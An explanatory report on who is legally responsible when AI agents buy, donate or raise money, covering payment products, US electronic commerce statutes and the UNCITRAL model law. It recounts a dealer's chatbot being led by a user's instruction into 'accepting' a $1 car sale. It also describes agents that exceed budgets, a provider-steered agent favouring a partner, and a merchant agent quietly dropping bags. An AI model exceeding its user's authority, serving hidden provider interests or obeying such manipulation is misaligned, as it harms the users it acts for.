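# Who is legally responsible when AI agents raise and spend money

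## What are AI agents doing with money, and what must the law decide?

An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. A chatbot asked about headphones replies with text, whereas an AI agent given the same request may visit several shops, compare delivery dates and fill a basket. Several companies now let such software pay as well. The same abilities would allow it to write to strangers asking for donations, or to send money to a charity or a political campaign.

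Legislatures and courts made most of the rules for these transactions before AI agents existed. They had in mind people who buy, sell, give and ask for money, and machines that carry out what a person has already decided. An AI agent fits neither description well. It chooses among options in a way that a vending machine does not, but it is not a legal person, so responsibility for what it does with money has to rest with one of the people or companies involved.

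An AI agent's user is the person or firm that gives it instructions and money, and its provider is the company that supplies and runs it as a service. Lawyers also use "agent" in a much older sense, for a person who agrees to act for another person (the principal) and under the principal's control. "Legal agent" refers to that person, not the software.

### One purchase, party by party

Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, gave the example of a person who tells ChatGPT to find wireless headphones for under $150, Quartz (2026) reported in June. Suppose the user buys them with ChatGPT Wallet, the payment feature OpenAI released on 13 November 2026, through a "dot", one of the always-on personal agents OpenAI launched in September.

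The user adds a card to Wallet once and tells the dot what to look for. OpenAI is the provider here, and also the model developer, since dots run on its own GPT-6 Astra, according to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of its launch announcement. When a company builds its AI agent on a model that another firm trained, the provider deals with the user but did not make the model that picks the headphones.

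*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how payment works once the dot has found a pair and prepared the order. The user reviews the items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. The approval creates a record of what the user allowed the dot to buy. The card network (American Express, Mastercard or Visa) then issues a payment token, which stands in for the real card and has its own number, security code and expiry date. Neither the dot nor the shop handles the real card details.

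The shop charges the token, usually through a payment provider such as Stripe or Adyen, and a fraud-screening firm may score the order. The network passes the request to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines it and later bills the user. The shop ships the headphones and keeps control of pricing, delivery and returns. The user keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item.

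Newswav's *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* describes a division of labour in which OpenAI supplies the technology that selects and initiates purchases, while Visa authorises payments and monitors them for fraud. Payment firms can check that a credential is valid and that an order does not look fraudulent, but they are badly placed to check whether the agent chose the headphones the user had in mind. If the user is donating instead of shopping, the money goes to a charity or a campaign, and no parcel arrives to reveal a mistake.

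Merchants also influence whether the chain forms. Amazon moved almost immediately to block Meta's agent, Muse, from shopping on its site (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). United Airlines announced in November that it would restrict AI agents' access to its digital platforms, including access through travel agencies (Steele, 2026).

### What the products allow in late 2026

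OpenAI's earlier shopping feature, Instant Checkout, let people buy inside ChatGPT. It was prone to errors, few merchants wanted to pay the fee, and OpenAI retired it in March 2026. Wallet is stricter about who decides on a purchase. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) presents it as the first wallet that both hides card details from agents and requires a security check for every purchase. OpenAI first offered Wallet to US subscribers on its expensive Pro plan. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI extended it to US subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan, who still approve each purchase.

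Meta launched Muse on 8 September, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". Early coverage suggested it could shop without supervision. Sataua (2026), in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*, described software that could do all three for a shopper, and Kitson (2026), in *Meta’s Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users*, expected it to buy on its own at stores that use Shopify.

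The Muse service Meta launched in the UK on 24 November is more restrained. Meta requires a separate approval for each purchase, even from a shopper who has already connected the store and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Payments through Stripe's Link wallet use a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. Faisal (2026), in *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK*, gives the same account and adds that Muse also checks with the user before sending an email.

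A user who connects an account to Muse can leave the searching, comparing and form-filling to it, but still decides whether to buy. A request to keep looking for a gift can stay open for days after the conversation that started it.

Dots are a slightly harder case because they seem to have a second route to the checkout. The check on every purchase is a feature of Wallet, but since 2 December dots can also sign in to websites with passwords that the user has saved, and many people keep a card on file with the shops they use. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a more general arrangement in which users set goals and define what a dot may do on its own, and OpenAI adds a separate check before a dot acts. How much a dot could buy through saved logins would presumably depend on those settings.

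This restraint comes partly from caution about the technology and partly from caution about the law. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that US electronic commerce law can let a person undo an erroneous purchase if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. Confirmation prompts therefore protect the seller and the provider as well as the shopper, and the Forum counts this among the reasons many platforms do not yet operate fully independently. Most consumers also say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money, Sataua reports.

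### From approving a purchase to approving an instruction

The companies do not expect this stage to last. Steele quotes OpenAI as foreseeing users who "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" by approving in advance everything within set spending limits, purchase categories or time periods. According to Fortune (2026), Visa expects that most transactions will still involve a human "at first", but in Forestell's headphone scenario the software finds a pair under $150 and buys it without a separate approval step.

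Businesses may start using AI agents to buy things before shoppers do. Mastercard gives the example of a coffee shop that authorises an AI agent to buy services from web and advertising firms for a launch campaign. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's coding agents, which could eventually buy computing services for themselves within limits that a user sets. Such purchases are small and frequent, so it seems unlikely that anyone would approve each one.

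In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of the company Integria AI, argues that people should not have to approve each purchase an AI agent makes. Wagman writes that an agent that needs permission every time is only a faster checkout button. But the essay also explains that payment systems assume a human decides on each purchase at the moment of payment, and that this assumption fails once approval moves "from the transaction to the instruction".

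When a user approves a transaction, such as a purchase of headphones, they have seen the exact pair, the shop and the total. If they later complain, the record of approval shows that they accepted the item that arrived. A user who approves an instruction has seen only a description that many pairs would satisfy. The record then shows that they accepted a range of items, but leaves open whether a sensible reader of the instruction would have picked this one.

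Transaction approval doesn't guarantee the right purchase either. GeekRadar notes that the wrong shoe size at the right price still produces a plausible total, and people tap through approval screens. But a shopper who does so has made their own mistake, and long-established law covers such mistakes.

People already authorize payments in advance. Under a standing order, a bank pays the rent every month, but the order fixes the payee and the amount, so the bank has nothing to interpret. An employee with a company card buys supplies without asking each time and interprets a great deal, but is a person whom the employer can question, dismiss or sue. An AI agent has something like the employee's discretion and the legal status of a standing order, and that combination strains the existing rules.

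In Wagman's example, a user asks an AI agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's AI agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The user authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the software ordered. A signed record of the instruction, which the industry calls a mandate, could prove what the user approved, but not that the software interpreted the instruction correctly.

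### Four questions about one payment

Arguments about such cases often slide between four questions that have separate answers.

Attribution concerns whose act the transaction was. The airline needs to know who its customer is, and a court would need to know whom to treat as having made the booking. Authority concerns what that person had allowed, such as whether permission to spend $5,000 on a holiday covered these flights on that weekend. Liability concerns the consequences, mainly who bears the cost. The source of the money is whoever owned it before the AI agent spent it or gave it away.

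Suppose a thief gets hold of a debit card and tells an AI agent to buy a laptop with it. The purchase is the thief's act, and the cardholder never allowed it. The money came out of the cardholder's account, but the bank or the shop will probably bear the loss because the thief has disappeared. The question "who is responsible?" therefore has three defensible answers, depending on whether it means who made the purchase, whose money was spent, or who bears the loss.

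The holiday case is harder because nobody behaved badly. The money was certainly the traveller's, and the bookings plausibly were too, since nobody else was buying a holiday. Whether the traveller allowed the bookings is arguable. Wagman lists five parties who might be liable: the user, for asking unclearly; the provider, if its model misinterpreted the request; the merchant, if its own AI agent got the traveller's agent to accept a worse deal; the platform that ranked the options; and the payment provider that moved the money. Fortune reported that Forestell, from the card network's side, has singled out a similar case, where the consumer's intent and the merchant's processing were both fine but "something happened in the middle".

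The Future of Privacy Forum argues that long-standing statutes already cover purchases by AI agents, including errors. Wagman's claim that no rule decides among the five parties is therefore too strong if it means that no law applies. But those statutes mainly govern buyers and sellers, and three of the five parties are neither. Providers have tried to fill this gap with contract terms that disclaim responsibility for dealings between users and merchants, though the Forum notes that a term putting the whole burden on the user may be unenforceable.

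An AI agent cannot itself be held legally responsible in the United States, because software has no legal personhood there. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that software cannot own property, take on obligations or pay damages, so a court has to look for a user, a developer, a platform operator or some other recognised party. The article draws on an analysis by the firm Gamma Law, which says the trouble with AI agents that hold wallets is that "they can move money without becoming legally responsible for what they do".

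The law treats an AI agent as someone's tool, however much it decides for itself, so the answer to each of the four questions has to be a person or a company. Usually several people or companies could be the answer, and the dispute is over which. Occasionally, when an AI agent holds money and has no identifiable owner, there may be nobody to name.

### Asking for money

When an AI agent spends money, the person most at risk is the user, who chose the software, set its limits and can switch it off. When an agent raises money, the risk falls mainly on donors, who did not choose the agent and cannot see its instructions, and also on the public, which relies on appeals being honest. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes dots as helpers for people who organise volunteer events, and as software that will "keep looking for leads" while a business grows. Software that finds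 customers could easily be used to find donors.

Payment safeguards do little when an agent sends an appeal for donations, because the donor reviews the amount and approves it on their own card, so every payment check passes. Any fault lies earlier, in the content of the message. The control that matters on the user's side is therefore permission to send messages, which Muse, for one, treats separately from permission to read them.

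Different bodies of law deal with these problems. Electronic commerce statutes cover whether a contract made by software binds the person using it. The main one in the United States is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 of the 50 states have adopted. A United Nations model law on automated contracting gives countries a template for rules on the same question, including when the outcome is unexpected. Principal-agent law covers the authority of people who act for others, and lawyers disagree about whether it can apply to software. Payment law divides losses among customers, banks and merchants. Fundraising law places duties on those who ask the public for money. Federal election law forbids political contributions in another person's name, so the central issue is where the money came from. Proposals for identity credentials and registration address cases where the responsible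 person is hard to find.

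## Does a purchase by an AI agent bind its user under US electronic commerce law?

A purchase by an AI agent probably binds its user in nearly every state, although the statutes reach that result less directly than many summaries suggest. In Total Retail's *As Agentic AI Usage Skyrockets, Retailers Face New Challenges and Risks*, Erin Fonte, a payments lawyer at Hunton Andrews Kurth, asks who bears the loss when a shopper tells an AI agent to buy two pairs of shoes and it buys 25. Suppose that each pair costs $100, that the shopper had let the agent check out with a saved card without asking for approval, and that the shop's website accepted the order automatically. Nobody on either side saw the number 25 until the boxes arrived, and the shopper has spent $2,500 instead of the intended $200.

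### A statute about form

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model text from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, becomes law only in states that enact it. The commissioners wanted to stop courts from refusing to enforce a deal merely because it was electronic rather than on paper. Courts consult the commissioners' official comments on each section but need not follow them. In an introductory note, the commissioners stress that UETA is "NOT a general contracting statute". Ordinary legal rules still determine what counts as an agreement, when a mistake excuses a buyer and who is responsible for whose acts.

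The shoe order falls within UETA because it is a commercial transaction and both sides chose to deal electronically, which a court can infer from the circumstances. Payment law governs the card payment separately.

### What counts as an electronic agent

Section 2 of UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses independently to start an action or respond to an electronic record, wholly or partly without review by an individual. Both the shopper's AI agent and the shop's checkout system fit this definition. An AI agent fits less clearly if its user approves every order, because an individual then reviews the purchase. The purchase would still be an "automated transaction" under UETA, which requires only that one side have no human reviewing it. The commissioners give the example of a customer who orders books from an imaginary Bookseller.com, where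 only the shop's side is automated.

The statute's drafters thought of an electronic agent as a tool. Their comment explains that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool "has no independent volition of its own". They also assumed that the software could perform only within its preset programming, but wrote that artificial intelligence might, within the useful life of the statute, produce electronic agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They quoted a 1996 law review article by Allen and Widdison about computers that learn from experience and devise new instructions for themselves. If such agents were developed, the drafters wrote, courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent to "recognize such new capabilities".

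This passage concerns only the definition, so a court could use it to keep very capable AI agents within UETA. The commissioners held users responsible because software lacked volition, but they did not explain whether a user should still be responsible for software that has acquired something like it. A shopper's lawyer could argue that the commissioners' reason no longer applies.

The argument looks weak in the shoe example, since software that turns 2 into 25 seems to be malfunctioning, not pursuing a plan of its own. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) also treats today's AI agents as tools, but the law firm Proskauer thinks an AI tool might one day have "much independent volition". Professor Hoffman, a guest on Consumer Finance Monitor's podcast, said that courts have historically adapted old doctrines to new technologies one case at a time (*Agentic Commerce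 Is Coming*, 2026). It is unclear whether that will be enough for AI agents.

### A contract that nobody read

Contract law normally requires two parties who intend to make a deal, but nobody intended to buy or sell 25 pairs of shoes. Section 14 of UETA addresses this objection by providing that a contract can form through the interaction of two electronic agents, even if no individual knew what they did or saw the resulting terms. A contract can also form between an electronic agent and a person, which would cover an AI agent that orders by email from a shoemaker who reads the messages. According to the commissioners, the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine".

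So the shopper cannot escape the contract just by showing that no human chose the number 25. Section 14 removes only that objection. It leaves the terms of the contract to other law and does not identify the person whom the contract binds. *Anumati* (2026), a technical proposal for how AI agents should consent to each other's policies, nevertheless cites the section for the claim that such contracts bind the human principal even if the principal is unaware of them. The best support for that claim is in the introductory note, where the commissioners wrote that the actions of electronic agents "will bind the user of the machine". A court would probably give the note some weight, although legislatures enact only the sections.

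Proskauer also sees a difficulty in the phrase "programing and use", which seems to rest on the assumption that the person who programs the machine and the person who uses it want much the same thing. An AI agent is programmed by its provider and used by the shopper, and their interests can diverge. Proskauer imagines a developer that builds its AI tool to buy from a preferred partner even when the partner's prices are poor. If a preference like that led to the purchase of the 25 pairs, part of the intention behind the sale would be the provider's. The firm doubts that a small divergence would shift liability away from the user, but it expects larger ones to raise harder questions.

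### Whose act was it?

Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record such as an order is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", and a party may prove this in any manner. The commissioners give three examples of a purchase order that counts as the buyer's act: the buyer types their own name in an email, an authorised employee types it for them, or the buyer's computer, programmed to restock when inventory runs low, sends the order. The restocking computer is the closest to the shoe case, but it sent the order its owner had programmed it to send, whereas the AI agent departed from its instruction.

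The shop would have to prove that the order was the shopper's, because the party seeking to enforce a contract bears the burden of proof, as the National Consumer Law Center's *Challenging Electronic Assent* explains. It would have a good deal of evidence, such as the login, the card, the delivery address and perhaps a signed mandate. Section 9 of UETA also mentions proof by a "security procedure", a method of verifying who sent a record or detecting errors in it, which can be as simple as a PIN or a telephone call. Such a procedure may defeat a claim that a hacker placed the order, but it creates no presumption, and the shopper can answer with evidence of forgery.

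Card networks are now producing evidence of this type. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), Visa requires the provider to authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated and keep transaction records. Such records would help prove that the order came from the shopper's AI agent, and would also prove that the shopper asked for two pairs. Section 9 does not settle what follows from that mismatch, because the effect of an attributed record depends on the context, any agreement between the parties and other law. For a human employee, a court would apply principal-agent law and ask what the employee had authority to do.

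The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, codified as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, leaves the same gap. A state that enacts the standard text of UETA can substitute it for E-SIGN's general rules. Under E-SIGN, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The clause does not specify when an action is attributable. The same section preserves other law on people's rights and obligations, except requirements for paper and ink.

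E-SIGN's definition of an electronic agent, which Proskauer quotes, adds that the agent acts without review by an individual "at the time of the action or response". An AI agent therefore still counts as an electronic agent if it checks out on Thursday under an instruction its user approved on Monday.

Together, these provisions do not settle whether the shopper is bound. E-SIGN protects the contract if the software's action is attributable to the shopper. UETA attributes the action to the shopper if it was the shopper's act, and the commissioners' comment treats it as the shopper's act if the software was the shopper's tool. That depends on the facts and on law outside both statutes. The comment also contrasts the machine with "the person operating or programing the machine", which could describe either the shopper or the provider. The shopper gives the AI agent its instructions, but the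 provider programs and runs it, and so arguably operates it as well. Proskauer's analysis of both statutes concludes that the answer depends on the terms of the transaction and general contract law.

The circularity probably does little harm in the shoe case. The shopper chose the software, gave it a card and told it to buy shoes, and nobody else involved was trying to buy any. It matters much more if someone stole the shopper's login, if the provider steered the purchase, or if nobody can tell who set the software running. Technical standards could help with some of these cases. Stanford Law School's *Agentic GenAI Transaction Systems* describes a research project testing whether a standard protocol for AI agents is a simple way to tie their actions to legal parties.

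### New York's separate statute

New York is the only state that has not adopted UETA. Its own statute took effect in August 1999, and the state updated it in 2002 to make it consistent with E-SIGN, according to the University at Buffalo. The *Electronic Signatures and Records Act*, as published in Laws of New York, lists nine sections, none of them about electronic agents, attribution or errors. Under *Use of electronic signatures* (New York State Senate, 2014), an electronic signature is as valid as a handwritten one, and the official who writes rules under the statute may not use those rules to apportion fault or liability.

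Proskauer suggests that a New York court deciding the shoe case might apply E-SIGN's clause on electronic agents or look to UETA and its comments for guidance. The contract would probably bind the shopper either way. But a New Yorker who wants to undo the order is worse off than a shopper elsewhere, because neither New York's statute nor E-SIGN has an equivalent of UETA's section on errors.

### Can the shopper undo the order?

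Section 10 of UETA covers changes or errors that occur in an electronic record during transmission between the parties. The outcome depends on who made the mistake and what the shop had agreed to check.

| How the order came to be for 25 pairs | Rule in section 10 | Can the shopper undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| The shopper typed 25 into the shop's own form, which had no review step | Paragraph 2 | Yes, with prompt notice and if the shoes go back unused |
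| The shop had agreed to check orders against a two-pair limit and failed to | Paragraph 1 | Yes, if the shopper followed the agreed procedure |
| The shopper asked an AI agent for two pairs and it ordered 25 | Paragraph 3, on the more natural reading | Only if the law of mistake or the contract allows it |
| The shopper meant two but typed 25 when instructing the AI agent | Disputed | Unclear |

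Commentators on AI agents usually cite paragraph 2. It protects an individual who makes an error in dealing with another person's electronic agent, if that electronic agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. A contract cannot take the protection away. The commissioners hoped this would push businesses to build safeguards, and suggested a confirmation screen.

In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, technology lawyer Diana Stern and Dazza Greenwood, who leads the Stanford project on AI agents' transactions, apply paragraph 2 to mistakes by the shopper's own AI agent. Their example is a shopping assistant that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They write that customers can reverse such a purchase if the AI agent gave them no means to prevent or correct the error, and that a provider's disclaimer cannot change this. The Future of Privacy Forum takes a similar view and describes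 the protection as applying even if the user made the error.

This is hard to reconcile with the text of paragraph 2, which covers only an error "made by the individual" while dealing with "the electronic agent of another person". The shopper made no error in asking for two pairs, and the AI agent was buying for the shopper, not for another person. The comment also limits paragraph 2 to human error. The commissioners call an error caused by the electronic agent a "system error" and apply the other paragraphs to it.

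To defend the wider reading of section 10, a shopper could argue that the AI agent belongs to the provider, so a badly worded instruction is an error in dealing with another person's electronic agent. But paragraph 2 would then give the shopper a remedy against the wrong party. It allows the individual to avoid a record that "the other person" received and requires them to return the goods to that same person. On this argument the other person is the provider, which did not sell the shoes. If the agent belongs to the provider, the order may also not have been the shopper's act at all, in which case the shopper does not need section 10.

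The better defence is that if the AI agent's order counts as the shopper's act under section 9, its error should count as the shopper's error too. And the error arose in dealing with the shop's checkout, which is plainly another person's electronic agent. The comment about system errors may not defeat this argument, because the commissioners seem to have been thinking of software on the shop's side. But the defence would not help many shoppers, because the protection disappears if the checkout offered a chance to correct the order, and many checkouts display the quantity before payment. If the AI agent clicked past that page, a court would have to decide whether showing the page only to software gave the individual a chance to correct the order.

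The answer could also vary by state, because some legislatures changed the wording of the section titled *Effect of change or error*. Colorado's version follows the standard text. Nevada's omits the requirement that the individual made the error, so a mistake by an AI agent at a shop's checkout comes much closer to qualifying there. Maine's requires only that the electronic agent be that "of a person", which would help a shopper who gave a mistyped instruction to their own AI agent. Vermont's (2019) includes errors "on the part of the individual", a phrase that might cover the individual's software. Judges begin with the enacted words, so these differences could matter even though they are probably not a policy on AI agents.

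Stern and Greenwood call the implications "largely untested" and ask whether, on their reading, any purchase by an AI agent would be final before the user could review it. A shop that could not tell whether a sale was final would hesitate to ship, which seems a strong reason for a court to prefer the narrower reading. Their advice that providers add a confirmation step is sound on either reading, because a customer who could have corrected an order and did not has arguably adopted it.

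Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* relies on paragraph 1 instead, and its argument is stronger. When two parties agree on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the order if the procedure would have caught the error. The commissioners explain that paragraph 1 covers machine errors as well as human ones, so it can apply to an AI agent's mistake. Consumer Reports gives the example of a retailer that agrees with a consumer on a spending limit for the consumer's AI agent, then fails to enforce it.

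This route is limited because the agreement has to be between the shopper and the shop. The limits in current AI products are mostly between a user and a provider, and a shop may never see them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a framework that would let third parties confirm automatically that an AI agent has its user's authorisation. If shops agreed with their customers to run such checks, paragraph 1 could protect far more people. However, a contract can exclude this protection, unlike the protection in paragraph 2.

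### What the law of mistake offers

If neither paragraph applies, paragraph 3 leaves the error to other law, including the law of mistake, and to the parties' contract. One of the commissioners' examples closely resembles the shoe case. A buyer orders 100 widgets, but the buyer's computer system changes the order to 1,000. The commissioners class this as a "change" that section 10 covers. Since no individual made an error, it seems to fall under paragraph 1 or, if the parties had not agreed on a procedure, under the law of mistake.

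Courts often take that law from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American case law. Stern and Greenwood set out its test for a mistake by one party. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract, it must have a material effect that harms the mistaken party, and that party must not bear the risk of it. Also, either the other side must have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable (extremely unfair).

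The shopper easily meets the first two conditions, because both the quantity and the price are wrong by a factor of more than 12. It is harder to say who bears the risk of the mistake. Someone who lets software check out unsupervised, knowing that it makes errors, has arguably accepted that risk. The provider's terms may also assign it to the user, although the shop is not a party to those terms. Whether the shop had reason to know of the mistake depends on the order. Twenty-five pairs in one size for a private address look strange, but a shop that supplies sports teams may see such orders every week. In one of Proskauer's examples, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and the AI tool orders 101 two-packs, which a seller might well notice.

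Some disappointing purchases contain no error of this kind. Proskauer also describes a user who asks for a hotel room in New York City for a conference in lower Manhattan and gets a cheaper room in Queens. The booking accurately records the AI agent's choice, which satisfied the instruction as written. Section 10 offers the user little help here, and the law of mistake probably not much more, since the hotel had no reason to suspect a problem.

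A user who cannot undo a purchase may still have a claim against the provider. Goodwin notes that customers can sue a platform for breach of contract or for exceeding the authority they delegated to it, even if the platform complied with the card networks' rules. Proskauer expects courts to look first at the provider's terms of service, including its disclaimers.

Many shoppers will never need these doctrines because they can return the 23 unwanted pairs. Desai and Riedl expect existing online commerce systems, including card services and selling platforms' protections, to handle most wrong purchases better than new rules would. They also point out that an AI agent cannot buy anything without the seller's cooperation, and a shop could cap the number of pairs per order. This is less reassuring for a nonrefundable flight, which the traveller cannot return.

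## What does the United Nations model law do with an outcome nobody expected?

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting attributes an action by software to the person who uses the software for that purpose, even if the result surprised that person. This is more direct than UETA, which attributes an order to the shopper if it was the shopper's act, a nearly circular test. A state that adopts the model law can add an optional article that stops the other side from relying on a result it knew, or should have known, the user did not expect.

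### A template with no recorded adopters

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts texts that countries can use to make their commercial laws more alike. It adopted the Model Law in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. Neither step made the Model Law binding, so a buyer or seller can rely on it only where a legislature has enacted it.

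No country appears to have enacted the model law on automated contracting yet. UNCITRAL (2026) lists which states have enacted its model laws in a table dated 1 September 2026. The table has no column for this law, and the latest one it covers is the 2022 law on digital identity services. This suggests that no state has enacted the new law but doesn't prove it, because UNCITRAL only invites states to report that they have used the text. More than 90 states had enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce by the time it adopted the new one.

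In a May 2026 note, UNCITRAL's secretariat (2026) called the uptake of UNCITRAL's electronic commerce texts "uneven" and outlined a single text that would combine six of them, including this model law. At its summer session, the Commission made decisions about that merger and about further work on automated contracting, according to eTrade for all.

Commonwealth countries may have the shortest route to enacting the model law. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Commonwealth launches model law to unlock growth in digital trade* describes a customisable template for its 56 member countries, launched in September 2025. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* explains that the template is meant to help them adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including the one on automated contracting. But the Slaw article also notes that Canada, a Commonwealth member, has adopted none of UNCITRAL's electronic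 commerce model laws since the first.

### Finding the person behind the action

The Model Law applies to an "automated system", a computer system that can act without the necessary review or intervention of a person. In the law's Guide to Enactment, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that because of the word "necessary", the definition still covers a system that a person oversees. An AI agent whose user approves every order therefore seems to qualify, though it fits UETA's definition of an electronic agent less clearly. The system may be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, or non-deterministic, as AI models usually are. UNCITRAL avoided the word "autonomous" because it might imply that software has a will of its own.

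Under Article 7, if the buyer and seller have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act something is, that procedure governs between them. They may have agreed to it in a contract with each other or by accepting the rules of the same online marketplace. A shop and a first-time customer will rarely have such an agreement. Without one, the law attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

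Article 7 then adds that an unexpected outcome does not by itself defeat attribution. The shopper who asked for two pairs of shoes and got 25 would therefore count as having ordered 25, even without knowing what the software was doing at each step. The shopper's surprise matters only afterwards, when a court applies the law of mistake or another rule that may undo the contract. Article 7 also leaves liability to other law. A court could decide that the order was the shopper's and still release the shopper from it, or make the provider pay for it.

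The Model Law covers only the formation and performance of contracts. An ordinary gift to a charity is usually not a contract, so the Model Law would probably not cover a donation by an AI agent. UNCITRAL suggests only that the law's concepts may offer guidance beyond contracts.

### When a provider runs the software

UNCITRAL's earlier texts assumed that a party to the contract, or someone working for that party, programmed or operated the system. The Model Law was drafted with the understanding that people also use systems run by other companies, over which they have little control. Anyone who shops with a dot or with Muse is in this position.

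The Guide tells courts to look for the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. It lists five factors that may help:

- who deployed the system
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action
- who gained from the action
- the nature and purpose of the contract
- trade usage and the parties' past practice

In the shoe case, the first two factors are ambiguous. The shopper deployed the AI agent by setting it to work on shoes, but the provider put it on the market and runs it. Control is also divided, because the shopper chose the goal and perhaps a budget, while the provider chose the model and the agent's instructions, which the shopper probably could not see. The remaining factors favour treating the order as the shopper's. The shopper gets the shoes, a sale to a home address is typical of a shopper rather than an AI company, and shops normally treat the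 account holder as the customer.

The answer is harder to accept if the provider steered the purchase, as in Proskauer's example of a developer that builds its tool to favour a partner. The provider then has more control over the action and gets some of the benefit. But attributing the order to the provider would make it the buyer of 25 pairs of shoes, which neither the shop, the shopper nor the provider intended. It seems better to treat the shopper as the buyer and let the shopper claim against the provider. The Model Law preserves any such claim but does not create one, because it does not govern dealings between users and companies that offer them systems as a service.

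Article 7 is clearer than UETA if someone steals the shopper's login. It attributes the order to the thief, who used the system to place it. The shop, however, sees only the shopper's account, and UNCITRAL treats the question of who really sent a message as a separate matter of authentication. Its 1996 model law sometimes lets a recipient rely on a message as the account holder's even though someone else sent it, so in a country that enacted both laws the shopper might still be responsible for the order.

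The Model Law also leaves principal-agent law in place. If an office manager uses an AI agent to order paper, the order may be the manager's act under article 7 and bind the firm under ordinary principal-agent rules.

### The optional way out

Under article 7 alone, the user would bear the risk of unexpected outcomes unless other law intervened. Article 8 reduces that risk, but UNCITRAL (2024) adopted it in square brackets, which mark it as optional. During the drafting, the prevailing view was that a special rule was unnecessary and might interfere with countries' existing contract law. Others thought some countries would find it useful, and the brackets were a compromise.

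Where a state has enacted article 8, the other party may not rely on the system's action if two things are true:

1. The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin doubts that the reasonableness standard will work well, because with AI "the unexpected is to be expected". It cites a study in which AI agents shopping for a mobile phone substantially exceeded the user's maximum budget 10% of the time, and close to 20% of the time when the budget was mid-range. A shop could argue that anyone who uses such software should expect it to overspend.

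That argument is too broad. The test in Article 8 concerns the particular action, and a person can know that an AI agent sometimes overspends without having reason to expect 25 pairs of shoes. The Guide records a supporting view from the negotiations, under which an action is unexpected if the user would have refused the contract, or accepted it only on fundamentally different terms, had they known of the action from the start.

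The other party's knowledge will probably decide more cases. Most shops could be expected to wonder about the order for 25 pairs. But in Wagman's holiday example, the airline had no way of knowing that the traveller wanted a different weekend, so article 8 would not release the traveller from the nonrefundable flights. Article 8 helps with absurd orders but not with plausible mistakes, which AI agents seem likely to make much more often.

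Article 8 is still broader than UETA in one respect. UETA's special protection for buyers probably covers only human slips, whereas article 8 covers bad outputs from a system that is working as designed, as well as programming errors and interference by outsiders. But the parties can agree to exclude article 8, so a shop could try to do this in its terms of sale. Consumer protection law, which the Model Law leaves intact, might prevent this.

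### The car for one dollar

Chris Bakke, a social media user, posted an exchange in which a General Motors dealer's chatbot appeared to sell him a new Chevy Tahoe for $1. Gilbert + Tobin recount that the chatbot accepted his offer after he told it to treat the deal as irrevocable. Its reply included the words "that's a legally binding offer – no takesies backsies".

If the dealer's state had enacted the whole Model Law, a contract would not be invalid under article 5 solely because no employee reviewed the exchange. The parties had not agreed on a procedure for attribution, so a court would attribute the acceptance to the person who used the chatbot for that purpose. The obvious candidate is the dealer, which put the chatbot on its website to attract business. Bakke arguably had more control over this particular reply, but if the acceptance were his, he would have made a contract with himself.

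The dealer's best objection is that it used the chatbot to answer questions about cars, not to sell them. A court should be wary of this objection, because almost any surprising action by a chatbot falls outside the purpose its user had in mind. If that were enough to keep the action from being attributed to the user, the rule that surprise does not matter would rarely apply.

Attributing the reply to the dealer would not make the sale valid. Ordinary contract law decides whether the reply was an acceptance, and a joke phrase that the customer had dictated is poor evidence of a serious deal. If a court found a contract anyway, article 8 would stop Bakke from relying on it, because no dealer could reasonably expect to sell a new car for a dollar and Bakke must have known that. The law of mistake would probably produce the same result in a state that has not adopted article 8.

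A chatbot that offered the car for a few thousand dollars below the list price would be a harder case, since the buyer might take it for a promotion. In a similar case, Moffatt v Air Canada, the airline's chatbot wrongly told customers that they could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. That answer did not look absurd, so article 8 would not have helped the airline.

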